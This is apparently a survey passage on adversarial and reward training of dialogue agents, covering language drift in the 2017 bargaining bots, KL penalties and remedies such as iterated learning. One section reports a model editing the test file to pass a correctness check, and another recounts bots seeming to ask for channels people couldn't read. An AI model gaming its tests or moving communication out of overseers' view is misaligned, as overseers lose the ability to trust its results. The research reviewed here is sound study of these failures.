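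Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of training GANs on words. Their experiments compare exposure bias only with the side effects of GAN training, so they don't show how much harm it does by itself. They also tested standalone sentences rather than conversational replies. Li and colleagues compared greedy decoding with full random sampling for chatbots but reported no temperature in between, so an imitator at a well-chosen temperature might have closed the gap there too.

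### Discriminators in large language models

Adversarial methods mostly fell out of favour after large language models arrived, as Wu, Brade and colleagues note in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025). Several groups have since revived them, usually with a discriminator built from the same kind of language model as the generator.

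One use of a discriminator is to copy a teacher model whose token probabilities are hidden. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained students on replies from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which gives users text but not the token probabilities that ordinary on-policy distillation needs. Their discriminator is a copy of the student that gives each reply a single score, and they train it to score the teacher's reply above the student's reply to the same prompt. The student writes eight replies per prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline.

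GPT-4o graded the student models on a scale where 50 means as good as its own answers. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after imitating the teacher and 50.8 after adversarial training, while the teacher scored 51.7. Adversarial training beat imitation for all five students on all four test sets, and human judges also preferred it.

The objection from *Language GANs Falling Short* applies here as well, because all these grades measure quality at a single sampling temperature, 0.8. A loss of variety is plausible, since in a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues the adversarial student concentrated on the outputs it could reproduce well, while the imitator spread over all of them. The imitator was still closer to the teacher in reply length. On the main test prompts, replies averaged 329 tokens for the teacher, 320 for the imitator and 414 for the adversarial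 student.

A simpler method, without a discriminator, may do as well. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected one reply per prompt from the untrained student. After brief imitation training, they trained the student to prefer the teacher's reply to its own earlier reply, which required no new samples during training. The method matched or beat the published adversarial scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, scored 0.9 points higher on average, and took about 4 hours instead of 40.

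Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the old replies with fresh ones during training, but scores fell from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when they made the replacement. Fresh replies should help if the student needs feedback on its current mistakes. They explain that the student's newer replies were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so the preference became unreliable. They say the method suits small students with much stronger teachers. An agent that already talks much like a person would have the same problem if it were trained to prefer human replies to its own.

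### Keeping the discriminator useful

A discriminator that gets too far ahead of the student model rejects everything, while one that falls behind has weaknesses the student can exploit. When Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator first and then froze it, the student's replies grew to as many as 1,300 tokens within about 300 steps, roughly four times the teacher's average. A discriminator that kept learning prevented this for thousands of steps.

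Most methods begin by warming up the generator and the discriminator so that neither starts far ahead of the other. Chi and colleagues train both on the teacher's replies for one pass through the data. Without a warm-up, the generator's text is too easy to tell apart from the teacher's, and the discriminator's scores carry too little information.

Later schedules also adjust how often the discriminator is updated. Li and colleagues updated theirs five times for each generator update. Wu and colleagues, whose model plays chords to a live melody, began with one discriminator update for every five generator updates. After 200 steps, they updated the discriminator only when the average of $-\ln(1-D)$ over the last three generator updates exceeded 1, which corresponds to the discriminator assigning a probability of about 63% that the music is real. Damani and colleagues pause their discriminator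 whenever it classifies at least 80% of the latest batch correctly.

A replay buffer stores earlier outputs so that the discriminator doesn't train only on the latest ones. In the example with two replies, it would hold text from both the ball-heavy and the hats-heavy periods, so the scores would swing less. Damani and colleagues draw half of each batch from recent outputs and half at random from all the generator's outputs that passed a correctness check.

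Reward clipping limits the score. The log-odds $\ln(D/(1-D))$ can be arbitrarily large, so without a limit a single overconfident classification could dominate an update. At $D = 0.999$ the score is 6.9, which a limit of 5 would reduce to 5. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) tested five clipping ranges on school mathematics. Accuracy was between 52% and 58%, and training without clipping also reached 58%.

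The table collects the measured effects of these choices. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Change to the method | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | No generator warm-up | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| Chi and colleagues | No discriminator warm-up | 50.8 | 49.0 |
| Chi and colleagues | Discriminator of 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion | 48.9 | 47.8 |
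| Fanconi and colleagues | No reward clipping, instead of limits of ±5 | 58% | 58% |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Discriminator ignores whether answers agree | 56% | 31% |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, the student did slightly worse than plain imitation, which scored 49.2. Changing what the discriminator learns to recognise had by far the largest effect (last row).

### Making correctness come first

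Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, so nobody has to specify one by hand. Fanconi and colleagues used it to teach models to reason from worked solutions. An ordinary discriminator could separate the expert's solutions from the model's by style alone, which would be a poor measure of the reasoning. They therefore counted the model's solution as a good example whenever its final answer matched the expert's. The bad examples were model solutions with different answers and expert solutions to which they had added errors.

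When the discriminator scored only the end of each solution, training with the resulting reward beat plain imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and subject. One model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 70.1% to 85.8%, close to the 89.0% it reached with a reward for correct answers. When the discriminator scored every token instead, that model's accuracy fell to 38.4%. Per-token rewards had slightly helped the 2017 chatbot, but they require many more scores that could be wrong, and Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to those errors.

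In July 2026, Damani and colleagues published a method that combines a correctness check with a discriminator trained on demonstrations. The check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the reward is that score multiplied by the discriminator's probability that the output came from the demonstrations. In one experiment, the model is given an arithmetic puzzle and returns both a solution and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by editing the test. The table shows the rewards for invented discriminator scores.

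| | Check | Discriminator | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Honest and wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Edited test | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, their average reward is 0.10 under the product, which is more than cheating gets, and 0.70 under the sum, which is less. In the experiment, the product also worked better than the sum on this task, but the choice made little difference for fixing faulty programs.

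With the product, accuracy on the puzzle rose from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. Cheating became more common around step 30, then fell back, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. Training on the check alone led to cheating in more than 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model. A cheating output can reuse most of that model's usual wording, so cheating may barely increase the penalty. The discriminator was trained on another model's solutions, 10% of which were also cheats, so the examples didn't have to be perfect.

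Fiction is the closest test of human-like language. Here, a language model that compared each generated story with a human one replaced the correctness check. Training on this judge alone made more than half the stories ominous in tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the mix of styles much closer to the human one. The share of stories that a second judge preferred to human ones rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below the share reached with the first judge's reward alone.

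In this test, plain imitation lowered the starting model's success rate and produced stories that lost coherence and got stuck in loops. Further training on the discriminator alone brought the stories closer to the human mix of styles and made them slightly more successful. This is some evidence against the older conclusion that imitation always performs best, but Damani and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.8, so testing other temperatures might change the comparison.

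When the discriminator in the fiction test read the stories themselves, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues therefore gave it summaries of features such as plot, style and tone instead, which made training more stable. But a summary leaves out most of the wording, so the discriminator could miss a strange phrase that didn't change the summary.

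## Rewarding agents for results in self-play

The score in the bargaining game depends only on who gets the books, hats and balls, unlike a discriminator's score, which depends imperfectly on how people write. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned their imitator to raise the bargaining score, and some of their early attempts became the best-known case of language drift.

### Practising against a fixed copy

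In the version they published, two copies of the imitator bargained with each other and only one of them, the learner, changed. After each conversation, a policy gradient raised or lowered the probability of every token the learner had written, with the weight

$$\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu), \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

Here $r$ is the learner's score, $\mu$ is its average score so far, and $T-t$ is the number of tokens between this one and the end of the dialogue. If the learner scores 8 when its average is 6, its last token gets a weight of 2 and a token 20 places earlier gets 0.72. The weight doesn't depend on whether the tokens form English.

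After every four reward updates, the training program made one corrective imitation update on human dialogues. The learning rate was 0.5 for imitation and 0.1 for reward, so if the gradients were all the same size, one imitation update would move the parameters further than four reward updates combined.

After 4,086 practice conversations, the learner's perplexity on human test dialogues was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for the imitator, an increase in log loss of only 0.07 per token. Lewis and colleagues note that the difference may reflect different decisions about what to ask for instead of worse English. When the learner ranked all the human messages in the test set, the one actually sent came 518th on average, slightly better than the imitator's 522nd.

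The table also includes dialogue rollouts, a method that does not change the agent's parameters. The agent samples ten candidate messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation after each, and sends the candidate with the highest average score.

| | Score against the imitator | Score against people | People's score | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
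| Imitation, then reward | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward and rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training made the agent much better against its practice partner but slightly worse against people. Rollouts with the imitator, without reward training, gave the best average score against people.

The agents that pursued a high score often repeated the same demand every turn. This works on an imitator that gives in too easily, but people walked away, even though doing so gave them a score of zero. *Deal of No Deal*, the slides for a talk by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues about the research, shows an agent that sent "I will take the balls and hat" four times to a person who eventually refused any deal.

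The agent with both reward training and rollouts averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal with a person. If it had reached deals as often as the imitator, that average would have given it 6.1 points overall instead of 4.6. It had little chance to learn the value of compromise because it rarely lost points for failing to compromise with its training partner.

The same agent also began opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest this happened because messages that start this way usually come near the end of the human transcripts, and further bargaining rarely follows. A model of those transcripts would therefore predict that the other side will accept. Each sentence is good English, so the drift is in how the agent uses the sentences, and it happened even though the partner never changed.

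### When both agents learned

Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". The paper includes no example or measurement of this, but the slides show an exchange in which one agent writes "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. The other answers "balls have zero to me" and repeats "to me" until the message ends. They continue like this for several turns, and the last message is a single "i" followed by full stops.

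Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the explanation that most reports repeated. The fact-checking site Snopes quotes him as saying, "There was no reward to sticking to English language". He compared the result to human shorthand, in which saying "the" five times might come to mean that the speaker wants five of something.

That example shows what such a code could look like, but it isn't a translation of the exchange. The researchers published no test of what the repeated words conveyed, and some may have conveyed nothing. In a translation experiment by Lee and colleagues, the program that wrote English also tended to repeat the same token, because its reward gave it no explicit reason to end a sentence. Lee and colleagues had to cap the length of its messages.

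The slides list two fixes: keeping one agent unchanged and mixing in imitation updates. Lewis and colleagues give no results for either fix alone, so their work doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The shutdown that wasn't

When Facebook announced the research in June 2017, it described the divergence and its decision to keep one model fixed. Alarmed news coverage followed about six weeks later. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), the Australian channel Seven News called the divergence an "artificial intelligence emergency", and several outlets reported that Facebook had shut the bots down.

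Lewis told Snopes that nobody had panicked and the project had continued. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they stopped the runs in which the agents no longer used English words as people do and changed the training. On 31 July, Batra published a post calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) reports Batra's complaint that journalists had confused changing an experiment's parameters with unplugging an AI.

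Some of the more careful accounts also contain errors. The Register rejected the shutdown story but attributed the gibberish to a software bug, whereas Lewis and Batra say the bots were not rewarded for using English. Snopes quotes a Fast Company article that called the two bots a generative adversarial network, but the system had no discriminator. Imitation did not cause the gibberish either. Batra said in Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal* that imitation alone "generates grammatical sentences" but makes poor negotiators.

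A similar story spread in early 2026, when bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to ask for private channels that people couldn't read. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) explains why the cause was almost certainly different. The bots ran on models whose parameters no longer changed, so no reward on the site could have reshaped their language. The models had been trained on science fiction and on forums where people often ask to talk privately. Batra added that their training text probably included coverage of the 2017 experiment.

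Some of the evidence was also false. A researcher traced two of the most widely shared screenshots to people marketing AI messaging apps, and a third showed a post that had never existed.

### How a shared code can reverse

Two agents can get a perfect score while using words to mean the opposite of what people mean by them. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) shows this with a small game. A speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". A listener reads the message and pushes a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square, and the reward depends only on the shape and the button.

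Let $a$ be the probability that the speaker sends the literally correct message, and $b$ the probability that the listener takes a message literally. The pair succeeds if both are literal or if both reverse the meaning. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward and its gradients are

$$J = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = 2b-1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = 2a-1$$

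Suppose the listener starts out mostly literal, with $b = 0.6$, but the speaker is unreliable, with $a = 0.3$. The speaker's gradient is 0.2 and the listener's is −0.4, so the speaker moves towards literal use while the listener moves away from it twice as fast. Soon $b$ falls below 0.5, the speaker also starts moving away from literal use, and both $a$ and $b$ end at zero. "Push red" now always means blue, and the pair earns the full reward of 1.

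Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever $a + b$ starts below 1. If the sum starts above 1, the pair settles on the literal meaning, which earns the same reward. Good imitation training makes it more likely that the sum starts above 1.

Fixing one partner can protect the words' meanings, but it limits how well the pair performs. If only the speaker learns and $b$ is fixed at 0.6, the speaker's gradient stays positive and $a$ rises to 1, so the speaker ends up using the words literally. The reward then stops at 0.6 because the listener still gets 40% of messages wrong.

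### What a KL penalty can prevent

A common safeguard charges the agent for moving away from the imitator. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability the imitator gives to message $y$, $r(y)$ the reward for that message, and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)}\right]$$

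To find the best $\pi$, we define a new distribution

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. When we put this into the objective, $p_0$ cancels and leaves

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = p^*$. The optimum is therefore proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

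If every message earns the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and the optimal policy is the imitator itself. So with any KL penalty, however small, the agent has a reason to drift from English only if an unusual wording earns more than the ordinary one.

Suppose a garbled message is 10,000 times less likely than the English one under the imitator but earns 0.1 more reward. At the optimum, the ratio of their probabilities is

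$$\frac{\pi(\text{garbled})}{\pi(\text{English})} = \frac{e^{0.1/\beta}}{10{,}000}$$

The garbled message becomes the more likely of the two when $0.1/\beta$ exceeds $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.21, which happens when $\beta$ falls below about 0.011. The table gives its probability if these are the only two messages.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of garbled messages |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 1.5% |
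| 0.01 | 69% |
| 0.005 | more than 99.9% |

The change is abrupt, so a setting that looks safe may be close to an unsafe one. The threshold also depends on the scale of the reward. If a programmer multiplies every score by ten, garbled text starts to win at a $\beta$ of 0.11.

There are also far more ways to garble a message than to write it well. If 1,000 different garbled messages each had the same small probability and the same extra reward, together they would be more likely than the English message once $\beta$ fell below about 0.043.

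The extra reward can come from a partner that responds better to an odd phrase, as the imitators apparently did to "I agree". A length penalty, like the one tested in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, can also supply it by directly rewarding clipped wording.

A KL penalty protects less against fluent messages with the wrong meaning. If the imitator is equally likely to write "i want the hats" and "i want the books", the agent can swap them without increasing the penalty. The penalty discourages the swap only to the extent that the imitator's requests depend on what the items are worth to it. This is another reason to give the imitator those values at every token. The KL penalty in Damani and colleagues' puzzle experiment failed to stop cheating for a similar reason.

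The derivation describes where training would end but not how quickly. A policy gradient can reinforce only messages that the agent samples. In 4,086 conversations with about three learner messages each, a message with a probability of one in 10,000 would come up about once. Drift is more likely to proceed through small changes that are each probable enough to occur often.

Imitation updates reduce the divergence from human text to the agent's, which is only about 0.11 for an agent that writes gibberish 10% of the time and is otherwise perfect. A KL penalty instead reduces the divergence from the agent's text to the imitator's, which is about 0.60 for the same agent if the imitator gives all that gibberish a combined probability of one in 10,000.

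### Fluency and photographs

The translation game makes remedies easier to compare because the researchers can check both the intermediate English and the final German. Lee and colleagues rewarded fluent English using the log probability of the message under a separate language model. The table gives BLEU scores with and without this reward and the reward for matching a photograph.

| Further training | English | German |
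|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the program that writes German | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both programs, rewarded for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| The same, with photographs | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| The same, with a language model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same, with a language model of captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| The same, with captions and photographs | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Freezing the program that writes English prevents drift but loses some of the improvement in German. The best combination almost restores the English and produces better German than the reward for German alone. So a constraint on language need not reduce performance, at least when the unconstrained agents have settled on a poor code.

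The reward for fluency is one half of a KL penalty. Expanding the divergence turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln p_0(y)] + \beta\, H(\pi)$$

The last term, the entropy of the agent's own messages, rewards variety. Lee and colleagues also used an entropy reward but weighted it separately. Their language model, too, scored the English without using the French sentence, so the score reflected whether the English was plausible but not whether it was a translation.

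The model trained with the fluency reward overused common tokens, especially quotation marks, which are frequent in the language model's training text but rare in captions. Using a language model trained on text similar to the captions improved the English more than adding photographs did.

The damage also varied by type of word. In a test on the programs' original training domain, the reward-only program produced 38% of the nouns in the human English, almost the same as the 39% produced by the program with a fluency reward. It produced 57% of determiners such as "the", compared with 72% with the fluency reward. Lee and colleagues suggest that content words matter most for getting the German right, so the program can earn the reward without good grammar.

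### Returning to human text, or to a recent self

Lu and colleagues ran the same game with a different training method that estimates how each English word affects the German loss. Their two programs improved the German by 11.3 BLEU points while the English fell by 10.2. When they froze the program that wrote English, the German improved by only 5.3.

Their remedy, seeded iterated learning, replaces human supervision with a cycle of copying:

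1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many examples.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages for a shorter time, let the receiving program adapt to the student, and start again.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A student that sees the teacher's messages only briefly should pick up regular patterns more easily than oddities. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable than the teacher's under a separate language model. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued training with reward alone, the English score dropped quickly.

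Seeded iterated learning improved the German by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. Lu and colleagues compared it with training on the task and the original human translations together. A small weight on the human data improved the German nearly as much but let the English drift. Larger weights stopped the drift, and one of them gave an English score 1.2 points higher than iterated learning did, but the German scores were 0.9 to 3.6 points lower.

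In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that combining task training with human data could fail late. In repeated runs, the English held up for about 150,000 steps and then collapsed. Weighting the human data more heavily delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

The updates from the task and from the human data began to pull the parameters in opposite directions at about the point of collapse, possibly because the human data came from talks while the task used captions. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The 2017 study's training was far shorter, and its imitation updates used dialogues from the bargaining game itself, which should reduce any such conflict.

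Iterated learning produced English that scored as fluent under a separate language model, but the trained program was worse at predicting what human translators had written. This may be because the student is never trained on human text again.

The researchers combined the methods by giving the teacher human data during its task training. This avoided the collapse and ended with the best English score, but it still predicted human translations less well than the method that used human data throughout.

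### Many tasks at once

Jacob and colleagues showed that adding a second game to the one with red and blue buttons can also prevent the reversal. In the second game, blue is correct for the triangle and red for the square. The two games have different speakers but share one listener.

Suppose both speakers start with a 0.3 chance of sending "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square, and the listener again starts at 0.6. The listener's gradient is −0.4 in the first game, away from the literal meaning, and +0.4 in the second, towards it, so at first the listener doesn't change. Meanwhile, each speaker adapts to a mostly literal listener, so the two learn opposite habits, each correct English for its own game. After that, both games move the listener towards the literal meaning.

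Jacob and colleagues prove that this always works if the listener starts above one half and the speakers start out the same. The proof covers only agents with a single parameter each.

They also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which one model issues orders and another moves an army. The first model could choose only from 500 orders that people had often written, so training could change what an order meant but not how it was worded. After imitation training, the pair won 30.3% of its games. Reward training on the standard rules raised this to 65.7%, and training on three versions of the rules raised it to 76.5%.

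To test for drift, the researchers paired the army's controller with an order-giver trained only to imitate people. A controller that still understood orders as people meant them should do better with this partner.

| How the controller trained | Games won with the new partner |
|---|---|
| One set of rules | 48.4% |
| One set of rules, with three times as many games | 59.2% |
| Three sets of rules | 60.7% |
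| Three sets of rules, with three times as many games | 67.2% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because those controllers played the same total number of games. Training on several tasks gave an advantage of only 1.5 percentage points in that comparison, and between 2.4 and 4.2 points with other new partners and rules. Much of the 12-point gap between the first and third rows may therefore come from extra practice.

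The researchers measured drift directly by checking how often an order to build one kind of unit produced another, and still found less of it with several tasks. In one common error, the controller built spearmen when ordered to build swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so the controller won more often when it misread the order, and the meaning of "swordsmen" shifted.

### Choosing the offer before the words

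Another approach uses the reward to train the agent's choice of moves but not its wording. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) divides a negotiator into three parts. A parser with hand-written rules reduces each message to a rough move, such as proposing a price of 150 dollars. A manager chooses the next move. A generator then finds a suitable human-written sentence, such as "How about $150?", and fills in the details.

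The manager first imitates the sequence of moves in human dialogues, then trains on reward. It chooses among fewer than ten types of move, and the reward changes only how it chooses. If the manager learns to hold out for a better price, the agent still uses sentences that people wrote.

He and colleagues tested the method on the game with books, hats and balls and on 6,682 new dialogues about second-hand goods advertised on Craigslist. They report that it avoided the degenerate language that earlier reward training produced, and that people found it negotiated in a more human-like way than word-by-word models did.

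This protection requires someone to write parsing rules for each kind of conversation, and it prevents the agent from saying anything that doesn't fit one of the moves. A strategy can also become strange even if every sentence is human. For example, He and colleagues tried rewarding the manager for the length of the dialogue, which encourages it to keep talking even when there is nothing left to negotiate.

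### Language models play the same game

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the bargaining game in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, using GPT-3.5, which already wrote fluent English. They gave the model the rules but no example dialogues. In each of ten rounds, it played 500 games against itself, and they fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average.

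This method is imitation training on transcripts of the model's own successes. Both players share the same parameters, so both change during training. The lack of a fixed partner led to divergence in 2017, but here the model became much better at bargaining with people.

| Standard game | Before self-play | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Score against itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Score against people | 0.8 | 4.9 |
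| Agreements with itself | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Agreements with people | 13.3% | 76.5% |

Almost all the improvement came from reaching more agreements. When GPT-3.5 played with itself, it averaged about 6 points per completed deal (its score divided by the agreement rate) both before and after training. With people, this average rose only from about 6.0 to 6.4. At first, GPT-3.5 often submitted invalid proposals or lost track of which items were in the game, and self-play mainly taught it to avoid these errors. Liao and colleagues also found no sign that it learned high-level strategy.

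Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on only 300 dialogues from the original human games achieved most of this improvement in one step, giving a score of 4.8 against people. Two rounds of self-play then raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5.

The language may have stayed usable because GPT-3.5 had learned from far more text than the 2017 network, which made garbled messages much less likely to appear in its games. Another possible reason is that the method copied whole successful dialogues and never lowered the probability of an English sentence after a negotiation went badly. Nobody has run the 2017 training on GPT-3.5 to separate these explanations.

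The language did change, however. In the standard game, the dialogues grew shorter and the vocabulary tended to shrink from round to round. Liao and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on a cooperative version, in which each player's reward was the sum of both players' points. In that version, the dialogues became much longer, and the vocabulary held steady or grew. The starting model and the training method were the same, so the difference came from the reward.

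## What copying human conversation does and does not teach

Training on reward can damage an agent's language, so imitation alone would be safer if it taught enough. Critics say transcripts leave out the speakers' goals, what they knew, and any link between words and the world. If the critics are right, bigger models and more transcripts won't supply what is missing.

### Goals

An imitator that perfectly copied the players in its transcripts would score as well as they do on average, so one that scores lower is copying them imperfectly. The 2017 imitator scored lower than the people it played against, but this supports the first criticism less than it seems to. Imitation does, however, give an agent no incentive to do better than the people in the transcripts.

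Text may also contain evidence of goals that people never stated. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning from text to working out gravity from the moon's movements. Human thought produced the text, much as gravity produced the movements, so a model that predicts text well enough may recover some of that thought. They think large models probably do some implicit planning, though less sophisticated than people's.

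In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games, such as whether to accept a proposed split of money. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version trained further as an assistant. The base model predicted better in 75 of 79 valid comparisons in bargaining and 25 of 26 in price negotiation.

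The advantage reversed in the first round and in games played only once, where the assistant versions won about four comparisons for each one they lost. Shapira and colleagues explain that further training moves predictions towards how people ought to behave, whereas people playing several rounds reciprocate and retaliate. A base model has apparently learned a good deal about such behaviour from text. But the study tested only prediction, and predicting that someone will reject a stingy offer is easier than writing a good counter-offer.

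Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, studied what training with reward adds to training on examples. In one game, a speaker describes an object and a listener must reconstruct it. The simplest version has ten kinds of object and ten words, and the agents see the correct meanings of only four words. Any code that gives each kind its own word solves the game. There are 10! (3,628,800) such codes, and 6! (720) of them match the four known words.

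Agents that learned the four words before practising together gave the remaining words separate meanings. When agents practised first, they invented a working code, but learning the four words afterwards broke it. Training corrected those words without adjusting the others, so different words came to mean the same thing. Agents can learn from the reward to keep words distinct, but all 720 codes earn the maximum reward, so they can't learn from it which one people use.

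In a harder game with photographs and English captions, practising together usually made the agents' English worse for a while, but the next round of imitation more than made up for the loss. Alternating practice and imitation worked better than imitation alone, and much better than imitation followed by one long period of practice. These were cooperative games with a single message, and the agents had not been pretrained on large amounts of text. A large language model may already have learned from text some of what practice taught these agents.

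Even a model that is told its goals may not pursue them. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gave four commercial models the roles of buyer and seller in a dispute over a sports jersey. Each agent had a personality profile and a list of how important issues such as a refund or an apology were to its role. The study compared 250 dialogues from each model with 248 between people.

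Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to people in its mix of negotiating strategies, but it also expressed the most anger, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.29 for people and about 0.5 for the other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away from 53% of its disputes, while Claude walked away from almost none. Some models negotiated in ways that contradicted their stated priorities. All four had been trained beyond imitation, so these faults can't be attributed to imitation alone. The people were role-playing and might behave differently in a real dispute.

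### Facts the transcript leaves out

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos, and the chatbot agrees. When asked again, it goes back to saying the menu has cheeseburgers.

When people in transcripts say what is on a menu, they have usually read it, so their statements are good evidence about the menu. A chatbot trained on those transcripts guesses what is on the menu, then predicts what comes next as if the guess came from someone who had read it. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, a term that describes the model's predictions and doesn't imply that it has beliefs.

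The same thing can happen in a negotiation. Suppose half the players in the transcripts mainly value hats and half mainly value books. Those who value hats say "I need the hats" 80% of the time and "I need the books" 20% of the time, and the percentages are reversed for those who value books. The players know their own values, but the imitator sees only the messages, in training and in use.

With nothing to go on, it asks for the hats half the time. Suppose it does so in a game where its hidden values favour books. Among people who said "I need the hats", the share who valued hats is

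$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

The partner, who doesn't know the imitator's values either, now offers it the hats for the books. In the transcripts, people who value hats accept this offer 90% of the time, and people who value books accept it 10%. The imitator therefore accepts with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. Repeating the request makes matters worse.

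| Times it has said "I need the hats" | Probability that it values hats, if its words count as evidence | Chance of accepting the hats | Chance of accepting if its words don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| 2 | 94% | 85% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 89% | 50% |

The right calculation leaves out the evidence from the agent's own words. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ what the agent said and $o$ what it observed afterwards. The first line below is the imitator's calculation and the second is the corrected one:

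$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the agent chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$. The agent can still learn from how the world responds to its words.

In this negotiation, the partner responds only to what the imitator says, so the imitator's conversations would follow the same distribution as the human ones. The imitator in effect makes up a character who likes hats and plays it consistently, which is what a simulated user should do. The mistake matters only when something outside the text depends on the hidden fact, such as the score or what the kitchen can cook.

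Feedback doesn't always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where one arm pays out 75% of the time and the others pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In two of three example runs, an imitator that didn't know the best arm settled on a wrong one.

When the agent pulls arm 3, it treats that choice as evidence that arm 3 is the best, which multiplies the odds of arm 3 over any other arm by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Getting no reward divides those odds by only 3, so each failed pull still doubles them. When the researchers stopped the agent from treating its own choices as evidence, it found the best arm in all three runs.

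A model that matched the human distribution exactly would have no exposure bias or misspecification, but it would still have this problem. Ortega and colleagues point out that no amount of model flexibility or data removes it. In their remedy, which resembles DAgger, the agent speaks, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies what the expert would have said.

Transcripts can't replace the expert. If the agent asks for the books where the person asked for the hats, the rest of that transcript no longer fits the conversation. Another transcript that begins with a request for the books may come from someone who valued the items differently.

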